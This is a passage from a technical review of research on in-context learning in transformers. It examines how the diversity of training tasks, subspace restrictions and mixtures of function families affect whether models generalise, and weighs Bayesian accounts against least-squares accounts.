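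They also tested tasks that lie midway between two listed ones, adjusting their length so that the midpoint was not unusually short. The list predictor could not solve these tasks with any of the list sizes tested. With 2⁵ listed tasks, the transformer did as poorly as the list predictor. With 2¹⁰ it did better than the list predictor but worse than ridge regression, and with 2¹⁵ it matched ridge regression.

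One possible explanation for the transformer's accuracy on new tasks is that it stores a long list of tasks only approximately. Raventós and colleagues tested this by replacing each listed task with a small Gaussian cloud and computing the Bayes predictor for the resulting prior. They chose the cloud width that gave the lowest error on new tasks. The transformer's error was still lower, so approximate storage of the list does not account for its accuracy.

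The threshold in the number of tasks rose from roughly 2¹⁴ in 8 dimensions to 2¹⁵ in 16 and 2¹⁶ in 32. This is much slower than the growth in the number of tasks needed to cover a sphere densely, which is exponential in dimension. The threshold in angle did not change with dimension.

Goddard and colleagues combined the two kinds of variety by training models on lists of 4 to 2,048 tasks, doubling the length each time, from each of the 12 caps. They trained four models for each of these 120 combinations, 480 in total. For each model they measured the error on new tasks near the cap's centre and in the band opposite it, and divided each error by the largest possible for vectors in that region. They counted a ratio below 0.01 as good. The largest possible error in the opposite band is 4, so a good result there means an error below 0.04, or 4% of the zero predictor's.

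| Training tasks | New tasks inside the cap | Tasks opposite the cap |
|---|---|---|
| few | poor | poor |
| many, from a narrow cap | good | poor |
| many, from a wide cap | good | good |

To generalize across the sphere, a model needs both many training tasks and a wide cap to draw them from. Training on many tasks from a narrow cap does not prepare the model for the rest of the sphere, and a few tasks from a wide cap are so sparse that the model fails even on new tasks from the same cap. The boundaries in the diagram run diagonally, so the number of tasks a model needs depends on how widely they are spread.

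These models generalised with at most 2,048 training tasks, far below the threshold of 2¹⁴ to 2¹⁵ that Raventós and colleagues found. But the diagram shows which models had a low error after a fixed 58,000 training steps, while the threshold is the number of tasks at which the effect of further training reverses. With longer training, some of the models in the diagram might have fitted their lists of training tasks more closely and lost accuracy on new tasks.

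Theory explains the effect of the number of training tasks better than the effect of their spread. Lu, Letey and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, solve a linear-attention model exactly and find a transition from memorising the training tasks to solving new ones as the number of tasks grows. No comparable solution exists for caps. Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, call the cap setup intractable and instead prove that a linear-attention model trained on tasks from several subspaces generalises to everything those tasks span. Even the narrowest cap spans all 10 dimensions, so the span cannot explain why the GPT-2-style model needs 120°.

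### A broader prior or an easier method

The wide-cap results have two possible explanations. The network may still be doing Bayesian inference, but with an implicit prior broader than the one its training tasks were drawn from. Or it may have learned a general regression method because that method is easier to learn than the exact Bayes predictor, in which case no prior explains its answers.

Goddard and colleagues leave open which prior would reproduce their results, and their noise-free tests cannot determine which one. On noise-free prompts with fewer examples than dimensions, any prior that treats all directions alike has a posterior mean exactly equal to the least-squares solution. This holds for a uniform distribution on the whole sphere, a Gaussian and many others. Success with shorter weights does rule out the uniform distribution on the unit sphere, because its Bayes predictor would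 still use weights of length 1. An implicit prior would have to include shorter vectors that never occurred in training.

The case for an easier method comes mostly from models trained on finite lists. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, followed 2-layer transformers through training. With lists of intermediate length, the models first came close to ridge regression and only later specialised in their listed tasks, losing accuracy on new ones. They explain this by a trade-off between training loss and complexity. Training first leads to ridge regression because it is simpler, then to the more complex list predictor once that predictor's lower loss outweighs its complexity. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) finds the same order in a solvable model of word sequences, where the specialised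 predictor appears only once the training tokens outnumber the parameters of the process that generates them.

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, turn the trade-off into a formula. They describe a network's prediction as a weighted average of the list predictor and the general predictor, which in linear regression is ridge regression. After N training steps, the log odds of the list predictor against the general one are

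γN^(1−α) · ΔL − C.

Here ΔL is how much lower the list predictor's training loss is, and C measures how much more complex that predictor is, estimated from the compressed size of its code and data. With three fitted constants (α, γ and one inside C), the formula explained 97% of the variance in the transformers' predictions on training tasks in linear regression. Wurgaft and colleagues leave extending it to new tasks for later work.

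They also disagree with Raventós and colleagues about long lists. Their account implies that a network trained on a long list should drift slowly toward the list predictor, not toward ridge regression. They observed such a drift in a simpler problem, estimating the mix of balls in an urn. If it also occurs in regression, the threshold in the number of tasks depends partly on training time.

For caps, the same trade-off would favour least squares when the cap is wide, because information about the cap then reduces the training loss very little. Noise makes each example less informative, so information about the cap stays useful for longer, which may be why the threshold rises to 135°. But the trade-off does not easily explain why the threshold is the same in 3 dimensions as in 10. The average task of a 120° cap scores 0.94 in 3 dimensions and 0.999 in 10, so information about the cap helps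 more in 3 dimensions, and a network should need a wider cap there before it switches to least squares.

Networks do not always learn the general method first, either. Early in training on a 45° cap, Goddard and colleagues' network performed like one that received only the component of each input along v. This is consistent with the network having learned the average task of its cap but not yet using the examples to find the other components of w. The average task is a simpler solution than least squares, and it is fairly accurate for a narrow cap.

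Whether ridge regression, the easier method, counts as non-Bayesian depends partly on the definition. Raventós and colleagues call it non-Bayesian for a network trained on a list because it is not the Bayes predictor for that list. Wurgaft and colleagues reply that it is the Bayes predictor for the distribution that produced the list, and that choosing it can be rational for a learner biased toward simple solutions. On their view, Bayesian reasoning occurs both during training, in the choice between methods, and within each prompt.

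The two readings make different predictions if one specifies the prior. Suppose the prior puts some probability on the listed tasks and the rest on a broad Gaussian. The Bayes predictor for this prior would rely on the list when a listed task fits the prompt and on the Gaussian when none does. In Wurgaft and colleagues' formula, by contrast, the weights depend on training and are the same for every prompt.

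Internal measurements suggest that networks can respond differently to the two kinds of prompt. In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) trained transformers on lists of tasks, including linear regressions in 6 dimensions. On listed tasks, middle-layer activations were close to a weighted average of one vector per task, with weights that tracked the posterior. On new tasks, the activations moved into a nearly perpendicular set of directions that carried summaries of the examples. These directions appeared only when the list was long enough. A network would show this switch if it used a prior with a listed part and a broad part, but also if it had learned two separate procedures.

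Prediction errors on long prompts cannot distinguish these possibilities, because any prior that allows the true task gives nearly the same prediction after enough examples. Short, noisy prompts are more informative because the prior still affects the prediction. Aswadi and colleagues recover an implicit prior from a network's own predictions. For networks trained on lists, this prior moves toward the broad Gaussian as the list grows.

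## Inputs or weights confined to a subspace during training

Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025), in *Transformers Don’t In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, trained transformers on 20-dimensional problems in which either the weight vectors or the inputs always lay in one fixed 10-dimensional subspace. This removed half of the directions from training, whereas even the narrowest caps of Goddard and colleagues spanned every dimension. When tested on the other ten dimensions, the models failed in both designs. A Bayes predictor would also fail if the weights had been restricted, but its formula would still work if the inputs had been, so only the failure with restricted inputs is a departure from Bayesian prediction.

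Hill and colleagues chose the training subspace A at random; B is its orthogonal complement. To restrict the weights, they projected each standard normal weight vector onto A and left the inputs unchanged. To restrict the inputs, they projected every input, including the query, onto A and left the weights unchanged. The outputs had no noise. The network size, prompt length and number of training steps matched those of Garg and colleagues. Training up to three times as long made no appreciable difference. Hill and colleagues do not divide squared errors by 20, so the zero predictor's mean error is 10 when the restricted vectors come from A or from B, and 20 when they come from the whole space.

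Garg and colleagues ran the opposite experiment. They trained on the whole space and tested on inputs from 10-dimensional subspaces, where the model performed almost as well. Hill and colleagues attribute such successes to the kind of shift, which they say is between the examples and the query rather than between training and test. That is true of the orthant test, but in the subspace test the examples and the query changed together. A more important difference is that Garg and colleagues' model had trained on inputs in every direction.

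### Restricted weights

If every weight vector lies in A, the part of an input that lies in B never affects the output. The Bayes predictor therefore projects the inputs onto A and applies least squares to the projections. On training prompts, it recovers w from 10 examples, while ordinary least squares given the same examples still has half the zero predictor's error.

Hill and colleagues trained transformers on regression tasks with weights confined to subspaces of 5, 10 and 15 dimensions, and the models learned to use this restriction. Each model's error levelled off once the number of examples reached the dimension of its subspace, whereas ordinary least squares would have needed 20 examples in all three cases.

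Now suppose that w lies in B. The outputs then depend only on the part of the inputs that the Bayes predictor discards. Because the inputs are Gaussian, this part is independent of the part it keeps, so to the Bayes predictor the outputs are pure noise with a variance of ‖w‖², which averages 10. With up to 10 examples, some vector in A still fits them exactly. From the 11th example on, the prompt is impossible under the prior, and only the limit of vanishing noise gives an answer, which is again least squares on the projected inputs. Its expected error with k examples, as a multiple of the zero predictor's, is

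1 + k / (9 − k) for k < 9, and 1 + 10 / (k − 11) for k > 11.

| Examples | Ordinary least squares | Bayes predictor for weights in A |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.75 | 2.3 |
| 8 | 0.60 | 9.0 |
| 10 | 0.50 | infinite |
| 15 | 0.25 | 3.5 |
| 20 | 0 | 2.1 |
| 40 | 0 | 1.3 |

The Bayes predictor does worse than always predicting zero at every prompt length, and its error approaches the zero predictor's only on very long prompts. In this design, a model that followed its training prior exactly would therefore also do worse than the zero predictor, so an error above the zero predictor's does not indicate erratic failure.

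Hill and colleagues report that the transformer did much worse on weights from B than on weights from A. Its error also rose gradually as they mixed more of B into the weight vector. The Bayesian account predicts both results. The paper's Bayesian baseline cannot show this, because it uses a standard normal prior over all 20 dimensions instead of the restricted prior.

They also estimated the weight vector implied by such a model's answers by holding the examples fixed and fitting a linear function to its predictions on many queries. The estimate had an average length of 0.35 within A and 0.04 within B. Weight vectors in training have a length of about 3.1, so these figures are probably on a different scale, and only their ratio is informative. Even the ratio is weak evidence unless the prompts' true weights extended into B, which the paper does not specify. If the true weights were entirely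 in A, least squares would also give an estimate with no component in B.

### Restricted inputs

When only the inputs are restricted, the prior over weights is the same in all 20 dimensions. The Bayes predictor's formula is then ordinary least squares, which solves a prompt with inputs from B after 10 examples. However, training doesn't push the network to apply this formula to inputs from B.

The network's first layer multiplies each input by a matrix. Because training inputs stay in A, the loss does not depend on what this matrix does to vectors in B. Plain gradient descent would leave that part of the matrix at its random initial values. AdamW, the optimiser that Hill and colleagues used, rescales each parameter's update separately, so it can change that part, but the loss does not guide the change. One of the ten missing directions is a partial exception. Each output enters through the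 same layer, as a vector with y in its first entry and zeros in the other 19, so training shapes the network's response to that direction, but only for outputs.

A true least-squares solver would still work if the embedding of B were random. Suppose the later layers read ten features from the embedding, which for familiar inputs are the coordinates within A. An input x from B then produces the features Gx, where G is a matrix that training has not shaped. If G is invertible, the outputs are still a linear function of the features, and least squares still gives the right answer because an invertible linear change of the inputs does not affect its predictions. The network's failure therefore means either that G is close to singular or that the later layers do not perform least squares on features with an unfamiliar scale and covariance. The GPT-2-style model's errors on small and skewed inputs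 make the second explanation plausible.

Hill and colleagues found that the transformer made large errors on inputs from B and on inputs from the whole space. Least squares solved the task after 10 examples for inputs from B and after 20 for inputs from the whole space. Adding noise to the training outputs did not improve the transformer's predictions on inputs from B.

They then blended the two subspaces, replacing each input x by

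t · P_A x + (1 − t) · P_B x,

where P_A and P_B project onto A and B. Except at t = 0 and t = 1, this is an invertible change of the inputs, so ordinary least squares remains exact with 20 examples. The transformer's error rose gradually as t fell from 1 to 0.

Hill and colleagues tested whether the network does least squares on the part of each input in A and ignores the rest, by comparing it with least squares on inputs projected onto A. The part of the output that depends on the ignored components then acts as noise, which gives projected least squares an expected error of 13.4(1 − t)² at 40 examples for t above 0. At t = 0.5 this is 3.4, compared with 5 for the zero predictor, whose error there is half its value at t = 0 or t = 1 because blending shortens the inputs. The transformer's errors did not match those of projected least squares, so it neither used the unfamiliar components correctly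 nor simply ignored them.

It is harder to establish whether the model did worse than the zero predictor, because Hill and colleagues do not include that predictor among their baselines. They plot the losses of individual prompts on an axis that runs to 30, three times the zero predictor's mean error on inputs from B. But weight vectors vary in length, so always predicting zero would give a loss above 25 on roughly one such prompt in a hundred. High losses on some prompts are therefore compatible with a collapse toward zero. The mismatch with projected least squares is evidence against a clean collapse, as are the network's internal activations, which vary irregularly between unfamiliar prompts. The model more likely fails erratically, and comparing several random seeds would test this directly.

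### The spectral signature

Hill and colleagues looked for a trace of unfamiliar inputs in the activations just before the linear readout. Their procedure has four steps:

1. For one prompt, collect the 256-entry activation vector at each of its 41 inputs and stack them into a matrix Z with one row per input.
2. Compute the singular value decomposition of Z. This gives a list of perpendicular directions in activation space, ordered by how much of Z lies along each.
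3. Pool the activations of 20 prompts from one distribution and decompose them in the same way, which gives a reference list of directions for that distribution.
4. Compare each direction of the single prompt with the reference direction at the same place in the list, using the cosine of the angle between them.

For the model with restricted inputs, the top two directions were almost identical across prompts from the training subspace. On inputs from B and from the whole space, these directions varied from prompt to prompt, and the singular values were larger, fell off more slowly and differed more between prompts. Hill and colleagues call the two stable directions a spectral signature.

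To measure how well the signature separates familiar from unfamiliar prompts, they fitted a two-dimensional Gaussian to the first two cosines of some training-subspace prompts and then counted how many new prompts fell within the region that should contain 95% of familiar ones.

| Training inputs | Test prompts from A | Test prompts from B |
|---|---|---|
| A only | 94% | 19% |
| whole space | 91% | 93% |

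For the second model, which was trained on inputs from the whole space, prompts from B were no different from prompts from A. The difference in the first row therefore comes from training, not from anything peculiar to B.

The two directions also account for most of the prediction. They contained 98.5% of the activations' length in the restricted model and 97% in the unrestricted one. Removing the other directions changed the predictions by a mean squared amount of 0.195 and 0.09, respectively. These changes are small compared with the outputs' variance of 10 or 20. But Garg and colleagues' model had an error of 0.012 on the same scale at 40 examples, so the other directions probably matter for precise answers.

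A network that outputs a single number could produce this pattern if each final activation vector consisted of a constant part and a part proportional to the prediction. Z would then have only two directions, the same for every prompt. The readout weights fit this interpretation. On familiar prompts, the top two directions accounted for about 90% of the readout vector's squared length and the next eight for less than 1%. On prompts from B, the shares were 35% and 39%.

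Prompts that matched the signature better tended to have lower losses, with a correlation of −0.56, or about 31% of the variance in loss. Hill and colleagues computed this over prompts from A and B together. Because the two groups differ in both loss and signature, the correlation could arise even if signature match and loss were uncorrelated within each group.

The experiments show that the network's final state differs measurably on inputs it never trained on, so the signature could help detect them. They do not identify the cause of the errors, since an untrained embedding, a solver that fails at unusual scales or a fault in a late layer would each disturb the final activations. Hill and colleagues did not test whether restoring the signature on an unfamiliar prompt improves the prediction. They also acknowledge that they do not know how the signature arises during training or which components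 produce it.

In a preliminary test on language, Qwen3-4B, an open-weight language model, had to decode words in which every letter had been shifted along the alphabet. It decoded 43% of words with a shift of 13, which is common in online text, and 10% with the rarer shift of 4. The activations differed in the same way as in the regression experiments, with less stable directions for the rarer shift.

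### Training tasks from one subspace or several

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning* (Kwon, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proves how a single layer of linear attention behaves when its training tasks come from subspaces. The inputs are standard normal. Under one training prior, the weight vectors come from a Gaussian on an r-dimensional subspace. Under the other, they come with equal probability from Gaussians on two orthogonal subspaces. Test tasks come from a subspace tilted by an angle θ from the first training subspace toward the second. When θ is strictly between 0° and 90°, these tasks have probability zero under both priors.

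After training on one subspace, the expected error in the limit of long prompts is

r sin²θ + σ²,

where σ² is the noise variance. The zero predictor's error, leaving out the noise, is r. The model therefore has a quarter of that error at 30°, half at 45° and all of it at 90°. If the subspace is tilted by different angles in different directions, r sin²θ becomes the sum of the individual sin²θᵢ. After training on two subspaces, the error can be brought as close to σ² as desired at every angle, given long enough prompts. The same holds for more than two mutually orthogonal subspaces and test subspaces that combine them.

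The mechanism is visible in the fixed matrix of the linear-attention formula. Along a direction in which the prior's weights have variance s, this matrix multiplies by

n s / ((n + 1) s + M),

where n is the number of examples in a training prompt and M is the total variance of the weights plus the noise variance. If s is zero, the factor is zero, and the layer discards that component of the weights. If s is positive, the factor approaches 1 as prompts get longer. For long prompts, the matrix is therefore a projection onto the span of the training tasks, meaning every direction that can be built from them.

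The prior enters this formula only through its covariance. A prior that draws each task from one of two subspaces has the same covariance as a single Gaussian that fills the space they span, so a single linear layer learns the same predictor from either prior. The layer therefore treats every combination of the training tasks as equally valid, which is why it succeeds on tasks that had probability zero in training.

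A Bayes predictor for two exact subspaces would use the fact that each training task lies in one of them. For a test task at 45°, it would settle on one subspace, and even with many examples its error would be about half that of always predicting zero. On short training prompts, it would do better than a method that uses only the span of the two subspaces. With two 5-dimensional subspaces and no noise, six examples are enough to identify a task's subspace and recover the weights, while the span method needs ten.

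Because it is simple, linear attention also needs longer prompts. For two 5-dimensional subspaces without noise, Kwon and colleagues' theorem guarantees an error below 1% of the zero predictor's once prompts have about 1,090 examples. With 200 examples, the guaranteed bound is about 5%.

They checked the results with a 6-layer GPT-2-style transformer, trained on noise-free prompts of 150 examples in 20 dimensions with 5-dimensional subspaces. After training on one subspace, its error on long prompts matched the r sin²θ formula. At 90°, that error was about the same as from always predicting zero, which means the model had collapsed onto the prior. Hill and colleagues don't give such a figure in their account of restricted weights. After training on two subspaces, the transformer's error approached zero at every angle.

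The exact Bayes predictor does not explain why the transformer failed at 45° after training on one subspace but succeeded after training on two. Kwon and colleagues gave the weights a variance of 10⁻⁵ outside the training subspaces to keep the covariance matrix invertible. With noise-free outputs, this variance is enough for the exact predictor to recover any weight vector from 20 examples, so it would succeed in both cases. If the variance were zero, it would fail at 45° in both.

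A Gaussian prior with the training covariance, ignoring the tiny variance, would account for both. Ignoring that variance adds almost nothing to the training error, since the components it produces contribute only 0.003% of the zero predictor's error. A test task at 90° has components more than 300 standard deviations out, so for the trained network it is effectively outside the prior's support. The long-prompt errors do not show that the transformer uses such a Gaussian prior in general, and training prompts with six to nine examples would test this better.

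The same pattern appeared with functions built from cosines. A GPT-2-style model trained on multiples of a single cosine did worse as the test functions moved away from that cosine. A model trained on three cosines, with each prompt using a multiple of only one, had negligible error on all mixtures of the three.

Kwon and colleagues also show that fine-tuning with low-rank adapters, which add a matrix of limited rank to the trained weights, can extend a linear-attention layer from one subspace to both. The added matrix needs only rank r, because the original weights already cover the first subspace.

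For restricted inputs, their analysis predicts a very different failure. Suppose the training inputs have variance 1 within a subspace and a tiny variance ε elsewhere, while the weights are unrestricted. The layer then stores an approximate inverse of the input covariance, which multiplies by about 1/ε outside the subspace. If test inputs have ordinary variance there, predictions are far too large, and the error grows as 1/ε². This scaling assumes unlimited examples in each training prompt. With 200 examples, a 5-dimensional subspace and ε = 10⁻⁵, the linear-attention formula gives a factor of 40 instead of 100,000, but the error on long test prompts is still about 1,500 times that of always predicting zero. If ε is exactly zero, as in Hill and colleagues' design, the training loss does not constrain the matrix outside the subspace, so the error depends on the values the matrix has there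 after training.

When the training weights are confined to a subspace, linear attention multiplies the missing directions by zero, so its error rises at most to that of always predicting zero. When the inputs are confined instead, it multiplies the missing directions by a large or arbitrary number, and the error has no such limit. In Kwon and colleagues' experiments, both the linear and the GPT-2-style model tolerated small changes in the input subspace, but their errors rose sharply with larger ones.

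### Whether these models do least squares

Hill and colleagues also compared the transformers with least squares on prompts like those used in training. When these prompts had more examples than dimensions, the transformers' error was several orders of magnitude higher. They take this as clear evidence that transformers do not emulate least squares even on familiar data. Garg and colleagues had reported nearly the same performance but described it as comparable to that of the optimal least-squares estimator.

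The two groups disagree mainly about the standard. Without noise, least squares is exact up to rounding error, so any approximation will look orders of magnitude worse on a logarithmic scale. Ridge regression is also a regression algorithm, and it too fell far short of least squares in Hill and colleagues' comparison. In 20 dimensions with 40 examples, a ridge penalty of about a third would give the normalised error of 0.0006 that Garg and colleagues measured for the network. But the network is not simply ridge regression with that penalty, which would give an error of about 0.07 at 20 examples, where the network's error was 0.02.

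Adding layers does not close the gap. Liu and colleagues, in their study of high-precision least squares, also trained deeper transformers, with up to 64 layers, on their 5-dimensional problems. At first, accuracy improved more with each layer than gradient descent improves with each step. The squared error then stalled at about 10⁻⁸, with little difference between 32 and 64 layers, whereas gradient descent reached an error almost a million times smaller. These networks therefore do not implement an exact solver, though they may implement an approximate one.

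Transformers can in principle compute exact least squares, at least for one input variable. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* (2026) gives a construction with masked linear attention. It also explains why most theories favour gradient descent. Attention multiplies parts of the prompt together, which gradient descent requires, but the closed-form solution also requires division. Gradient descent approximates this division through repeated multiplication and addition. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) builds a small transformer that uses layer normalisation to compute the closed-form estimate. Some networks trained to output that estimate, with a penalty favouring sparse weights, relied mainly on the same construction, along with another mechanism. All test queries came from the training distribution,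 so it is unknown whether the learned solution works outside it.

A network can also follow an algorithm and still fail on unfamiliar prompts. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) compared trained transformers with gradient descent whose step size had been tuned on the training distribution. When the range of the inputs or the size of the weights changed, the two still had similar errors, though less so for deeper networks. A few steps of gradient descent with a fixed step size can be inaccurate on inputs of a new scale, so a transformer that departs from least squares on those inputs may still be using gradient descent.

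Plain gradient descent cannot explain Hill and colleagues' results because it treats A and B alike, but trained networks need not use plain gradient descent. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes theoretical results in which each gradient step is multiplied by a preconditioner, a learned matrix adapted to the training tasks. The matrix in Kwon and colleagues' analysis is a preconditioner, and it accounts exactly for the failure on restricted weights. Hill and colleagues' evidence therefore counts against ordinary least squares and plain gradient descent, but not against every algorithm that stores information about its training distribution.

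Their experiment with noisy training outputs supports this reading. A transformer trained on noisy outputs and tested without noise performed about as well as ridge regression, and worse than both least squares and a transformer trained without noise. Hill and colleagues cite this as another example of dependence on training data. The Bayes predictor for noisy training would also behave this way, since it keeps its ridge penalty when the test outputs have no noise.

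Adversarial prompts, in which someone alters an example to force a chosen wrong prediction, provide separate evidence that transformers differ from least squares. *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (2024) reports that the two methods' predictions on such prompts diverged further as the target became less typical of training.

*The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) interprets Hill and colleagues' results as consistent with transformers memorising rather than implementing an algorithm. It says the results do not directly contradict theorems on the optimality of transformers, which concern other classes of functions and a different notion of implementing an algorithm. "Memorisation" is a misleading word for what the restricted-weight models did, because each training prompt had a new weight vector, and on new tasks from A the models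 estimated the weights from about as many examples as the subspace has dimensions. They had stored the subspace itself, which let them use fewer examples than least squares.

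## Functions from outside the training families

The test functions in the subspace experiments were all linear, but a prompt can also come from a different kind of function, such as a quadratic given to a model trained on linear functions. The model can then be described as finding the function in its training family that best fits the examples, or as computing a posterior from a prior that excludes the true function. These descriptions often agree because, as with a finite list of tasks, the posterior concentrates on the best-fitting functions when the prompt is long or the noise is small. They can differ when several functions fit equally well or when the prior contains several families.

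### Linear functions in a ReLU prior

Garg and colleagues trained one model on random two-layer networks with 20 inputs and 100 hidden ReLU units,

f(x) = Σ aᵢ ReLU(wᵢᵀx),

where the wᵢ are standard normal and each aᵢ has variance 2/100. On new networks from this prior, the model's normalised error with 100 examples was 0.17. A network of the same shape, fitted to the prompt's examples with a variant of gradient descent, had the same error. They then tested the model on linear functions.

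| Examples | Transformer | Network fitted to the prompt | Least squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0 |
| 50 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.003 | 0 |

Linear functions are inside the support of the ReLU prior, so this is not success on a new family. For any number z, ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, so two hidden units can compute any linear function exactly. The prior gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of the weights that do so.

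Linear functions are not even very foreign to this prior. Because ReLU(z) is z/2 + |z|/2, every network in the family splits into two parts:

f(x) = ½ (Σ aᵢwᵢ)ᵀx + ½ Σ aᵢ|wᵢᵀx|.

The first part is linear and accounts, on average, for half of the squared output. The model therefore had to learn a random linear function from every training prompt, along with a second part that takes the same value at x and −x. A linear test function is a draw in which the second part is zero.

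Under this prior the other part can be nonzero, so the Bayes predictor learns linear functions more slowly than least squares does. In the limit of very wide networks, the prior becomes a Gaussian process, meaning that the function's values at any set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. A rough calculation in this limit gives the Bayes predictor errors of 0.3, 0.04 and 0.005 at 20, 50 and 100 examples. The transformer's errors are a little higher at each length. They are about as consistent with an approximate posterior as with a network trained on the prompt. The prior is not misspecified here, so the test cannot show what the model does when the prior is misspecified.

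### Fitting one family with another

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?*, trained separate GPT-2-style models on linear functions wᵀx, quadratic functions wᵀx² (where x² squares each coordinate) and two-layer ReLU networks, all with 20 inputs. They tested each model on all three families, including the two excluded from its training. For comparison, they used gradient descent to fit a function from each model's training family to the same examples.

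Given enough examples, each transformer's error on an unfamiliar family was close to that of the fitted function from its training family. On unfamiliar families, the linear and quadratic models also had an error peak at 20 examples. Least squares has the same peak when outputs are noisy, and here the part of the output that the training family cannot represent acts as noise.

How much a model can gain this way depends on how the families overlap. The table shows the share of the zero predictor's error that remains after the best possible fit, calculated for standard normal inputs and weights. The families in the last two rows come from a later test by Wang and colleagues.

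| Test function | Best linear fit | Best quadratic fit |
|---|---|---|
| linear | 0 | 1 |
| quadratic | 1 | 0 |
| ReLU network | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| cubic, wᵀx³ | 0.4 | 1 |
| linear plus quadratic | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Linear and quadratic functions are uncorrelated, so the best linear fit to a quadratic function is zero. Least squares approaches this fit slowly, and with 100 examples its error is still about 1.3 times that of always predicting zero. A linear model that faithfully follows least squares therefore does worse on a quadratic prompt than predicting zero at every length past the peak in error. Its error falls after the peak because its predictions gradually return to zero.

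For the linear model, the best fit and the misspecified posterior both lead to least squares, so they cannot be distinguished. The same holds for the quadratic model with squared inputs. ReLU networks are different in principle, because many of them fit 100 examples exactly and there is no single best fit. Gradient descent and the posterior mean would then give different predictions, but Wang and colleagues compare the transformer only with gradient descent.

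The comparison curves also only approximate least squares. The models were fitted for 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.001. If the loss was the mean squared error, that leaves about an eighth of the weight unfitted in a direction of average variance.

Wang and colleagues then varied the number of training weight vectors from 1,000 to 1,000,000. None of the models improved on quadratic functions or ReLU networks, even though the largest number was well above the threshold at which Raventós and colleagues' models began to solve new linear tasks. The two results are compatible, although Wang and colleagues present theirs as refuting the earlier one. Adding weight vectors brings the prior closer to the full Gaussian distribution over linear functions, and the Bayes predictor for that distribution also fails on quadratics.

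A further experiment separated new rules from new labels. Each output was a row from a fixed table of vectors. The row number was 0.4wᵀx rounded down, plus a shift s that stayed the same throughout the prompt. A model could solve the task by inferring w, finding an example in the same class as the query and copying its label. Models trained on a wider range of shifts did better on labels from rows not used in training. When a quadratic rule replaced the linear one, the wider range of shifts made no difference. The training prior gives zero probability to the shifts that produce unseen labels, so the models did more than fit the best function in the prior, but they extended it only to new labels and not to new rules.

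### Choosing between families

If the prior contains several families, the posterior mean is a weighted average of the answers each family would give. Panwar and colleagues write it as

ŷ = β₁ŷ₁ + … + βₘŷₘ, with βᵢ = αᵢpᵢ(P) / Σⱼ αⱼpⱼ(P),

where ŷᵢ is the Bayes prediction for family i, αᵢ the family's share of training, and pᵢ(P) the probability density of the prompt under it.

They tested this with two families of weight vectors in 10 dimensions, for which every term can be computed. The first coordinate was 3 in one family and −3 in the other, and the remaining coordinates were standard normal in both. Suppose the first example has x₁ = 1 and an output of 3, and the squares of its other coordinates sum to 9. The odds are then e² to 1 in favour of the first family, which gives it a weight of 0.88. The posterior mean for the first coordinate of the weight vector is 3 × (0.88 − 0.12), or about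 2.3, whereas an algorithm that first picked a family and then solved the task would use 3.

The transformer's errors matched those of the exact posterior mean almost perfectly. The weights that Panwar and colleagues recovered from its predictions were also nearly identical to the posterior mean at every prompt length. On this evidence, the model does not need a separate step to recognise the family.

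The transformer's preferences among functions followed its training prior. When Panwar and colleagues trained one on sums of sines and cosines with frequencies up to 10, all equally common, it showed no preference for low frequencies on short prompts. When either low or high frequencies were more common in training, it preferred those. Even on functions from the prior, transformers did not always match the Bayes predictor. For functions built from random cosine features of 10-dimensional inputs, the error was much higher than that of the exact solution and hardly improved after about 15 examples.

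Panwar and colleagues trained a model on a mixture of linear functions with Gaussian weights and functions whose 20 weights are each 1 or −1. When they divided the outputs by √20, the model stopped exploiting the sign structure and followed least squares on both kinds of prompt. The exact Bayes predictor would do the same, although Panwar and colleagues suggest that the model may not be robust to a change of distribution. The division turns the weights of 1 and −1 into about 0.22 and −0.22, which the sign-vector family rules out, so all the posterior probability goes to the Gaussian family, for which the Bayes prediction is least squares. The test therefore separates the model from a rule that chooses the closest fit within the sign-vector family, which would have behaved differently.

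Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023) studied selection at a larger scale in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*. They used the architecture of Garg and colleagues but trained on about a billion prompts and scaled every family's outputs to the same variance. One mixture combined dense linear functions in 20 dimensions with sparse ones that have only two nonzero weights. A model trained on equal shares of both was nearly as accurate on each family as one trained on that family alone. Other proportions added small errors that disappeared as the prompt grew. Mixtures of dense linear functions and ReLU networks gave similar results. Models trained on only one family did poorly on the other.

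The smallest model, with 0.2 million parameters, was worse at choosing between dense and sparse functions, and models of up to 1.2 million parameters were clearly worse than the largest on sparse prompts. *Can Transformers In-Context Learn Task Mixtures?* adds that error does not fall steadily as examples are added when a function family is rare in training. An exact Bayes predictor can also behave this way. More examples reduce its expected error over the whole prior, but on a rare family it may favor a common one until it has seen enough examples.

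In a sharper test that included functions of intermediate sparsity, Yadlowsky and colleagues varied the number of nonzero weights and gave the mixture-trained model 16 examples from each function. With very few or very many nonzero weights, the model's predictions were nearly identical to those of the corresponding single-family model. With about four, they fell between those of the two single-family models.

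The transformer averaged the two families' predictions rather than choosing the single best family, but the exact posterior would not average them here. The main experiments had no noise, and a function with two nonzero weights can almost never fit 16 outputs from a function with four. The sparse family therefore has zero likelihood, and the posterior mean equals the dense family's prediction. The transformer behaved as if the sparse family tolerated some error, as a posterior with noise in the likelihood would. Its behavior can therefore be distinguished from the exact posterior for its training prior, but not from a posterior with a suitable noise level.

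### Selection when no family is correct

Wang and colleagues also trained a model on linear functions, quadratic functions and ReLU networks together, then tested it on four unseen families: square-root functions, cubic functions, sums of linear and quadratic functions, and networks with sigmoid units. On each one, its error was close to that of the best of the three models trained on a single family. The sums are the most informative case because least squares with both x and x² as inputs would solve them exactly from 40 examples, yet the mixture-trained model did only about as well as the best single-family model.

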